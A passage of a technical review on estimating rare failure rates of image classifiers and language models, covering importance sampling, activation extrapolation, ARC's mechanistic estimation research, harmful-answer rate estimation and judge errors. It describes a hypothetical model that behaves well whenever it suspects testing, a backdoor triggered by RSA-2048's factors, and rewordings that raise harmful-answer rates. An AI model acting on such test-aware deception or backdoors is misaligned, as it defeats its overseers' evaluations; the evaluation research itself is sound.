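| Webb and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise around one image | 784 and 3,072 | 5 × 10⁹ direct draws | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
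| Webb and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise around one image | 3,072 | 5 × 10⁶ direct draws | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tit and colleagues, MNIST | Uniform noise around one image | 784 | Long run of the same method | None independently |
| Tit and colleagues, ImageNet | Uniform noise around one image | About 150,000 | None | None |
| Bai and colleagues, telescope data | Gaussian noise around one example | 10 | None | None |
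| Wang, Dong and colleagues, MNIST | Random changes to one image | 784 | 10⁶ direct draws | 10⁻⁴ |

The evidence for these estimators on images is therefore good for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁸ on small networks, and much weaker for lower rates. As in Ford and colleagues' experiments, the failures were measured under isotropic noise added to single images, not on new photographs.

A low failure rate around one image is weak evidence about the rate over all images. Tit and colleagues point out that the overall rate under noise is usually high enough to estimate by direct sampling, because a few fragile images account for most of the failures. If 1% of images each have a failure rate of 10% under noise, the overall rate is at least 10⁻³, even if every other image has a rate of 10⁻¹².

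Suppose a tester runs a perfect estimator on 100 random images and finds a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ around each. By the rule of three, up to 3% of images could still be fragile, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁶ would take about three million images, as many as a direct test would need if it found no failures.

Avoiding this would require a simulation that moves from one realistic image to another. Adding noise to a photograph only produces a noisier photograph. The method of Bai and colleagues allows Gaussians with unequal variances and mixtures of Gaussians, but natural images follow neither exactly. Tit and colleagues start from a Gaussian draw and use a formula to turn it into noise. An image generator could replace that formula, so that small changes to the draw would produce other realistic images. The result would be the failure rate on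 the generator's images, which could be far lower than the rate on real photographs if the generator rarely produced the unusual ones on which the classifier fails.

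## Estimating how often rare inputs make a language model fail

A language model's input is a list of tokens, and replacing one token can change the meaning of the whole text. A tester therefore has to choose a distribution over texts, rather than add a little Gaussian noise as she could with a photograph. Wu and Hilton tested rare-event estimators on the simplest such distributions, in which each token is drawn independently.

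### The test problem

Their models were three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary, the model computes a score, or logit, and it outputs the token with the highest one. "Failure" in these tests means that the output is a particular target token t. If Mᵢ(x) is the logit of token i on input x, the failure set E contains every x for which

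Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every other token i.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, none of which resembles ordinary writing. The texts are 21 to 34 tokens long. One distribution consists of common English words in random order, and others use Spanish words, Python code or hexadecimal characters instead.

To obtain reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution, each with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with a probability near 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in the sample, so its reference probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

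Each estimation method was limited to about 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, direct sampling has a 94% chance of never producing a token whose probability is 10⁻⁶.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws from a proposal distribution that favors failures and then reweights the draws. Finding a good proposal for text is difficult.

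Independent token gradient importance sampling keeps the tokens independent but changes how common each one is. At position i, the proposal is

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × e^(sᵢ(token)/T),

where pᵢ is the original distribution and T is a constant that controls the strength of the change. The score sᵢ estimates, from the model's gradient, how much the token raises the logit of t on average. If T is 1 and one token raises the logit by 2 more than another does, its relative frequency rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The scores start at zero. The method draws 256 inputs, updates the scores from their gradients, and repeats this 256 times. Its final estimate is the average over all the batches.

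Drawing tokens independently works poorly when tokens matter in combination. Suppose the logit of t is high only when the last two tokens match. Independent draws can favor particular tokens, but not matching pairs in general. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling can favor matching pairs because its proposal, which is proportional to p(x)e^(Mₜ(x)/T), scores the whole text. It draws from this proposal with a Markov chain. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change.

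Both methods have to find inputs that produce t. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from internal values

The other two methods need no such input. They fit a distribution to values inside the model on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often that distribution would produce t. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. Their main version, quadratic logit decomposition, has five steps:

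1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, and each time record the 512 internal values from which it computes the logits.
2. Rescale these vectors so that they have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make t the top token, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to d.
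5. Combine every a with every b, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and report the share that would make t the top token.

The last step is quick because the region that produces t is convex. Logits are linear in the internal values, so the points where t's logit exceeds that of any one other token form a half-space, and the region that produces t is the intersection of 48,261 such half-spaces. For a given b, the values of a that land in this region therefore form a single interval, and the method only has to count the recorded values inside it.

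Recombination can produce failures that the sample does not contain. Suppose a and b are independent standard Gaussians, and t appears when their sum exceeds 6.72, which happens with probability 10⁻⁶. The sum is most likely to reach 6.72 when a and b are each about 3.36. Among 65,536 inputs, about 25 have an a that large and about 25 have a b that large, but probably none has a sum above 6.72. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion combinations, and about 4,300 of them have a sum above 6.72.

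The gain depends on how much each of the two parts, a and b, matters. Wu and Hilton calculate that a token of probability p takes roughly p^(−1/2) samples if a and b matter equally, p^(−5/9) if b matters twice as much as a, and 1/p if only a matters. For p = 10⁻⁹, these are about 32,000, 100,000 and a billion samples.

Gaussian logit difference is a simpler baseline. It measures the gap between the logit of t and the highest logit on each input, assumes these gaps follow a Gaussian distribution, and estimates how often t would have the highest logit.

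### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It punishes underestimates more heavily: an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. They also measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gave the same overall picture and is easier to interpret. The table converts that measure into a typical error factor, averaged over the eight distributions. A factor of 5 means that estimates were typically five times too high or too low.

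| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The constant guess stands in for direct sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Importance sampling did best on average at every model size. Treating tokens as independent worked well for the one-layer model but got worse as the models got larger, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

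The ranking did not hold for every distribution. With the four-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition beat the Metropolis–Hastings method on Spanish words but did worse than even Gaussian logit difference on hexadecimal characters.

A tester would see larger errors than these in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which a tester who needs the estimator would usually lack. The table shows the errors after this correction, and even then the best method was typically off by a factor of four or more.

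The comparison also leaves out an advantage of extrapolation. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while importance sampling needs new ones for each. For 256 tokens, importance sampling therefore needs about 17 million runs, while quadratic logit decomposition still needs only 65,536. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten both importance samplers in the test.

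### What extrapolation assumes about the geometry

Step 3 of quadratic logit decomposition finds a design point among internal values rather than inputs. If the region for t were a single half-space, d would be perpendicular to its edge, b would have no effect, and the method would be no better than direct sampling. It does better only because many half-spaces bound the region, so b affects how large a must be.

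Step 2 removes unequal variance, just as rescaling does for Gaussian inputs, and 65,536 samples are plenty for estimating the covariance of 512 values. The main obstacle is that step 5 assumes a and b are independent, and removing correlations does not make them so. Suppose that on 0.1% of inputs both parts are large, each with a random sign, and that on all other inputs both are small. The two parts are uncorrelated. If t appears when both are large and positive, its true probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, but recombination gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ because it does not account for the parts becoming large together.

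More samples would not correct that error. Similarly, when Wu and Hilton ran the method with far more than 65,536 samples, it improved and then leveled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. Errors from an uneven split between a and b should disappear as the sample grows, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence.

The accuracy of Gaussian logit difference depends on the shape of the tail. If the mean logit gap is 4.75 standard deviations above zero, a Gaussian gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ that the gap closes. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, whose tails fall exponentially, gives about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

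### The case for using a model's internals

Despite these results, the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, still favors methods that need no failing input, because some failures are too hard to find by search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

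The Center is most concerned about a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its failure rate would be tiny but higher than that of a harmless model. An estimator would not have to be precise to detect the difference. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failing inputs that the search finds. Training with an estimate made from the model's internal values could reduce failures that no search had found.

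The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowledge of a model's structure might reduce the number of samples needed. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws for a rough estimate, while sampling each condition separately would need about a million draws per condition. Estimating the rate to within about 17% would take 10⁸ draws per condition, still far fewer than direct sampling needs.

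Real networks do not come with such a list of conditions. One way to look for structure is to approximate the distribution of internal values at each layer in turn, for example with a Gaussian, and use it to calculate the next layer's distribution. The Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how a network computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but if the approximation cannot represent how the answer depends on the input, it treats the answers as two separate coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

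### Matching random sampling

In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is a conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator with three properties:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the model on N random inputs.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of direct sampling with N draws.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that inputs it has not examined behave like those it has.

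The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure, provided the explanation is not much longer than the network's list of parameters. The principle averages the error over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just state the answer. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a structural argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs the estimator checks. Direct sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and the rest as 0 until it had a structural reason to do otherwise.

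Matching the squared error of direct sampling is easy when failures are rare, because always guessing zero does at least as well whenever N is below 1/p. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point with a combination lock. The Center expects estimators that match sampling in every case to far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

### Results on random networks

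The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and isotropic Gaussian inputs. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each value.

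Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values at each layer by their cumulants, without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order measure departures from a Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates those of each layer from the layer before. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a given high accuracy faster than direct sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while their experiments mostly used the more common rectified linear units.

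To test the method on rare events, the researchers counted an output as a failure when a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 direct draws. At failure rates near 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was below 30%. Direct sampling would need about six million draws to match that accuracy. The method outperformed every alternative they tried at failure rates down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

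These savings are in arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the Center has not optimized the code. The method also works less well in deep networks. In tests of estimating the average output of networks with eight hidden layers, the version that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than direct sampling.

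In a wide random network, the values at each layer are nearly Gaussian, so a few low-order corrections are enough. But training can make particular high-order cumulants matter much more, and the estimator would then need guidance on which ones to include. The Center hopes to build up that guidance during training, with a small update at every step.

The Center's work on half-spaces has a similar limit. The Center has an algorithm that matches direct sampling at estimating how much of a sphere lies in the intersection of randomly chosen half-spaces. The language model problem is similar because the region for a token is also an intersection of half-spaces. But as of 2025, the Center had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions vary more in some dimensions than in others, or for half-spaces that a network has learned.

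The Center has since invited others to improve its algorithms for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Whether good estimates are possible

Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every model. The Center accepts this but argues that accuracy in every case is unnecessary. Its example is a logical formula whose clauses are each satisfied by seven of the eight possible settings of their three variables. If the formula has 100 clauses and they are treated as independent, a random setting satisfies them all with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over random formulas, but it can be far too low for a formula that someone chose because it has many solutions.

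A trained network is like the chosen formula, because training selects its parameters. The Center answers that the training process contains information about how it selected them, so an estimator that follows training could use that information. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, gives another reason to follow training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be equally opaque, inspecting them after training would be useless. But according to the same account, the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate.

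David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, doubts that the task is feasible. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random dictionary words, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he sees no hope of adding up their probabilities. The Center usually replies that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows" about the probability. Matolcsi writes that after a year at the Center he still cannot explain what this means. If it means finding a scheming model's own estimate of the probability, he considers that a separate problem that calculations over input distributions do not address.

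When Matolcsi wrote, the Center's extrapolation method had performed worse than importance sampling. The 2026 results show that a method based on a network's internals can far outperform direct sampling on rare events, but they cover only random networks with Gaussian inputs, so they do not bear on his ChatGPT example.

### Which inputs the estimate covers

Even a perfect analysis of a model gives a failure rate only for the input distribution that the tester specifies. Matolcsi supposes that a model fails on prompts with three unusual properties, each of which appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is 8 × 10⁻¹². If instead a tenth of the prompts with any one property have all three, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.5 million times higher, but a sample of 10,000 prompts would still probably include none with all three. This correlation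 comes from how people write prompts, and the model's weights need not reflect it.

In its 2026 account, the Center proposes learning the input distribution from samples while analyzing the model mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped a model to deceive its testers, but nothing has shaped the data that way. For example, a tester who knows that the inputs are Gaussian with an unknown mean can estimate the mean from samples and use it to calculate the model's average output. This is more accurate than running the model on the same samples. The approach helps much less with Matolcsi's example, because the samples contain too little information about the rare combination. The Center has spent little time on the problem.

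When someone may choose inputs deliberately, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. But if every list of 30 tokens from their models' vocabulary is equally likely, each has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁴¹. To detect a model that fails on just one list, an estimator would have to distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁴¹ from zero. The definition of failure would also have to be strict enough that a harmless model never met it by accident.

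Matolcsi's hardest case, which he credits to the Center's founder Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers cannot produce these factors, although the model could easily check them. A random 1,024-bit number has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the factors, so even a correct estimate would be far too small to influence training. The Center agrees that its input distributions would have to include texts that nobody can yet generate, and Matolcsi knows of no proposal for doing this.

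## Estimating how often a language model produces a rare harmful output

A tester who fixes the prompt doesn't have to choose a distribution over inputs. The only randomness is in how the model picks its words, and the model computes the exact probability of each choice. Its failure rate on that prompt is the total probability of all the harmful texts it could write.

### Reweighting a text token by token

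At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text y of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

A model can compute this product for any text, including text that another model wrote. A tester can therefore use importance sampling, drawing outputs from a proposal q, an altered model that fails more often. Each failure y gets the weight p(y)/q(y), which is a product of one ratio per token.

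Small differences between the two models multiply over a long text. If the ratios are independent and the average squared ratio is 1.05 per token, the average squared weight over 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A widened Gaussian fails in high dimensions for the same reason, except that the ratios multiply across dimensions instead of tokens.

### A test on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues used this approach on the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier. Their proposal is a version of the tested model altered to give harmful answers more often. Two adjustments limit the weights. The first blends the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. If the original's share of the blend is a, no token's ratio can exceed 1/a. The second switches to the original model after a set number of tokens, so every later ratio is 1. They chose the settings by automatic search on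 a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

For five open-weight models, importance sampling estimates from 1,000 draws per request mostly agreed with direct sampling of 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and that 500 draws can estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviors.

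The reference sample is too small to check the lowest of these rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 draws contain one failure on average. Even at 10⁻³, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Leaving out requests for which direct sampling found no failure also distorts the comparison. About 10% of requests with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ will produce a failure in 10,000 draws, and the reference rate for those requests will be at least ten times too high.

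A request's failure rate also depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised its estimated failure rate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Direct sampling supports the higher estimates. On 100 requests, 100 draws from Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is too low to check by direct sampling in practice.

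### When the altered model misses some failures

An altered model can fail often and still give a bad estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error after N draws into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the altered model's texts that fail, and D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failing texts. D is zero if the alteration multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

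D can look small in a sample when it is actually enormous. As in the earlier examples of opposite half-spaces, if the altered model almost never produces one common kind of failure, most samples will miss that kind. These samples give estimates that are far too low, although their weights look even.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent this while training the altered model. Each training step rewards a signal related to the failure and penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights in the current batch become too uneven. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights across a batch do not prove that the altered model covers every kind of failure, because any kind it misses would not appear in the batch.

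Estimates of very low rates were mostly checked on harmless events whose probability could also be found another way, such as a particular token appearing within the next 50 tokens. At each step, the model gives that token's probability even when it picks a different one. Adding up these probabilities over the 50 steps, stopping early if the token appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears. Every ordinary text therefore provides information about a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the reference rates had relative errors of about 1%.

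For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 draws from the altered model put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling needed about 92 million draws. The direct-sampling figure follows from the rule of three, because a sample of that size is very unlikely to be off by a factor of ten unless it contains no failures. Training the altered model took another 38,400 texts, but the whole procedure still used about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

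The method reduced compute much less for events that required three particular tokens, by at most a factor of 35 when training is included. For a three-token combination with a probability of 0.7%, training made the method use about 150 times as much compute as direct sampling.

These tests also had a good training signal because the probability of the target token was available. There is no such formula for the probability of a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step toward the failure as the signal. For example, if the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and destroying data, the signal could be a delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes draws on harmless texts, while one that is too narrow misses some failures and can cause the collapse described above. Of the outputs they tested, the closest to harmful output was text that a simple classifier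 rated as profane.

### Rewriting from a random point

A method from statistical physics avoids training an altered model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start with a complete text, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the result so that, over many steps, texts appear with probability proportional to

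p(y)e^(−λφ(y)),

where φ(y) is a score for the text. At λ = 0 this is the original distribution, and a negative λ favors high scores. They run the procedure at several values of λ and combine the samples into one estimate of how often each score occurs. The procedure needs only the model's texts, so a tester could use it on a model whose weights are private.

The paper's test model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, and one of the paper's scores measures how hard a text is to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the paper's method estimated the probabilities of scores far rarer than any that direct sampling could measure. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave some of these stories a high probability. However, doubling the length of the runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly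 their full value, and there are no independent values to check them against.

Like subset simulation, the method needs a score that changes gradually as a text gets closer to failing. Dorman and colleagues note that a property that is zero for nearly every text would need a smoother substitute. Yang and colleagues tested the method on their single-token events, using somewhat more computation than for their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

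### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model that commonly gives harmful answers. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the token scores of the two versions in varying proportions. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly along a straight line as the blend approaches the safer model, as long as the rate is below 50%. They measure the rate at blends where failures are common and extend the line to the safer model. For example, if the rate is 10% at 40% of the way to the safer model and 1% at 60%, the line gives 10⁻⁴ for the safer model. If the slope halves after the last measurement, the true rate is 10⁻³.

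Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts on which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 attempts, and tried to predict which ones would succeed at least once in 100,000. Their method sorted the prompts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This comparison measured sorting rather than the accuracy of the estimated rates, and a method can sort prompts perfectly even if every rate it gives is ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested drew from the less safe model itself, without adjustments like those of Angell and colleagues.

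Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labels at only one point on the line. They use versions of a model from before and after training that made a failure rarer, and they amplify the failure by reversing the change that the training made. Let α measure the amount of amplification. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing texts y, so the slope of its logarithm is

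d ln P/dα = the average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over failing texts drawn at α.

The token probabilities give this derivative for each text, so one batch gives both the failure rate at that point and the slope of the line through it. To choose the point, ALE tries many values of α without labeling any texts and measures how far each one moves the model's output from the original. It then picks a value at which failures should be common but the line has not begun to level off.

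ALE was tested on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with short pieces of code that could contain a security flaw. With 1,024 labeled texts per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few times 10⁻⁵.

The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate. The table compares the two for some of the longer pieces of code. "Coverage" is the share of directly counted failures whose exact code also appears among the amplified failures.

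| Directly measured rate | Coverage | Extrapolated estimate ÷ measured rate | Importance sampling estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was less accurate when coverage was low, and sometimes badly wrong. In the first row, its estimate was nearly 80 times too low, yet its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the measured rate. A tester would not know the coverage, because calculating it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

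### Forecasts across prompts

A few answers per prompt can give an accurate average failure rate without identifying which prompts are dangerous. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a test of Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with 5 answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts with no unsafe answers in the first 5, 16% had at least one within 150.

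Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its testers tried. They start with the failure probability p of each test prompt. Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues used the probability of a specific hand-written answer as a proxy for p, because estimating p by sampling took too much computation.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain the forecast in detail. A suitable score for each prompt is ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line. It has three steps:

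1. Rank the M test prompts by score, and estimate S at the i-th highest score as i/(M + 1).
2. Fit a straight line to ln S for the highest few scores, such as the top ten.
3. Find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻². Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then halves ln p, where p is the failure probability of the worst prompt. If this pattern continues, the forecast for the worst prompt is 10% among 10,000 prompts and 32% among 100,000. In the main example of Jones and colleagues, the deployment was 100 times the size of the test set.

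Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error. Random variation in the top few scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the tail is not straight, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test set lacks a rare kind of dangerous prompt, the forecast is too low. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that fails half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one, while a million prompts in use would include about ten. If the other prompts lead to a forecast that the worst prompt will fail 1% of the time, the forecast will be 50 times too low.

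Forecasts were also too low on real prompts for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The prompts were chatbot prompts marked as toxic, and a response counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast made from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the highest scores in the deployment set. They allow only changes that would lower a prompt's score, so that the model is less likely to match a high forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about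 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3. The training cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the full set.

Angell and colleagues forecast without fitting a line. They estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of test prompts with failure probabilities of at most τ. This gave accurate predictions when they randomly divided their rewordings into a test set and a deployment set. But with 25 rewordings per request, almost every request had some in both sets, so the deployment set contained hardly any new kinds of request. The formula also assigns zero probability to any new prompt having a higher failure probability than every test prompt.

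Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small public trial, and updating the forecast during deployment. This would help as usage changes, but the test sets would still lack any rare kind of prompt that no one had sent yet.

### Assumptions about unseen failures

Each method has to assume something about failures that its sample does not contain.

| Method | What must be true of unseen failures | Extent of the checks |
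|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | The altered model produces every important kind | Rates down to about 10⁻³ |
| Importance sampling, Yang and colleagues | The same, which requires a training signal that favors every kind | Rates down to 10⁻⁹, for harmless events |
| Rewriting, Dorman and colleagues | The score rises gradually toward every kind | Rates down to about 10⁻⁵ |
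| Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri | The line stays straight as far as the safer model | Whether a prompt fails at all in 100,000 runs |
| Extrapolation, Reichherzer and colleagues | The slope at one point holds for the rest of the line | Rates down to a few times 10⁻⁵ |
| Forecasts across prompts, Jones and colleagues | The tail stays straight, and the test set includes every important kind of prompt | Deployments about 100 times the size of the test set |

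Importance sampling is correct on average whatever the shape of the line, as long as the altered model can produce every failing text. Extrapolation can give a good estimate even when the amplified model rarely produces the original model's failures, but only if the trend continues. A large disagreement between the two estimates is a sign that at least one is wrong, which is why Reichherzer and colleagues report both. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because both can be too low, as they were in the third row of the results, by factors of about 8 and 24.

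### Errors by the judge

Most of these methods also need a judge, usually another language model, to decide which texts are harmful. Let s be the share of harmful texts that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

m = sp + f(1 − p)

of all texts. For rare failures, s matters much less than f. A judge that misses a quarter of harmful texts lowers the estimate by a quarter. A judge with f = 10⁻⁴ gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁴ whether the true rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹².

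A tester can solve for p from s and f, but she needs to know f very precisely. If p is 10⁻⁶ and f is 10⁻⁴, estimating p to within 10% requires knowing f to within about 10⁻⁷. Measuring f that precisely would take around 10¹⁰ texts already known to be harmless, a hundred times as many as direct sampling would need with a perfect judge.

Published checks of judges use far fewer answers. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a person on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 80%. Their figures imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 answers the person considered safe, a false-alarm rate of 16%. The rate must be much lower on ordinary answers, because the same judge flagged only 0.63% of all answers from another model, Gemma 3n E4B. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the answers being judged, so a rate measured on one set may not apply to another.

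False alarms also accumulate when testers ask whether a prompt ever fails. If the false-alarm rate f is 10⁻⁴, a prompt that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 draws. Angell and colleagues found that 74% of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B eventually succeed. False alarms can't explain most of that 74% unless they are much more common on Llama's answers than on Olmo-3-7B's, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the same requests to Olmo. Pernice and Aranguri ran each prompt 100,000 times, so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ would be enough to flag 63% of safe prompts.

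The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoid this problem because a program can check for a token or a security flaw. For harmful answers, people could review every text the judge flags, which removes false alarms if the reviewers are reliable. With direct sampling at p = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻⁴, they would read about 100 false alarms for each real failure. A batch of 1,024 texts from an altered model is small enough for people to label without a judge.

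## Failure rates of driverless cars in simulation and on the road

Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and US companies must report their crashes to federal regulators. If each mile counts as one random draw and a crash of a given severity counts as a failure, this record is a very large direct sample. It now gives good estimates of the injury rate, but not of the death rate.

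### Miles needed to show that deaths are rare

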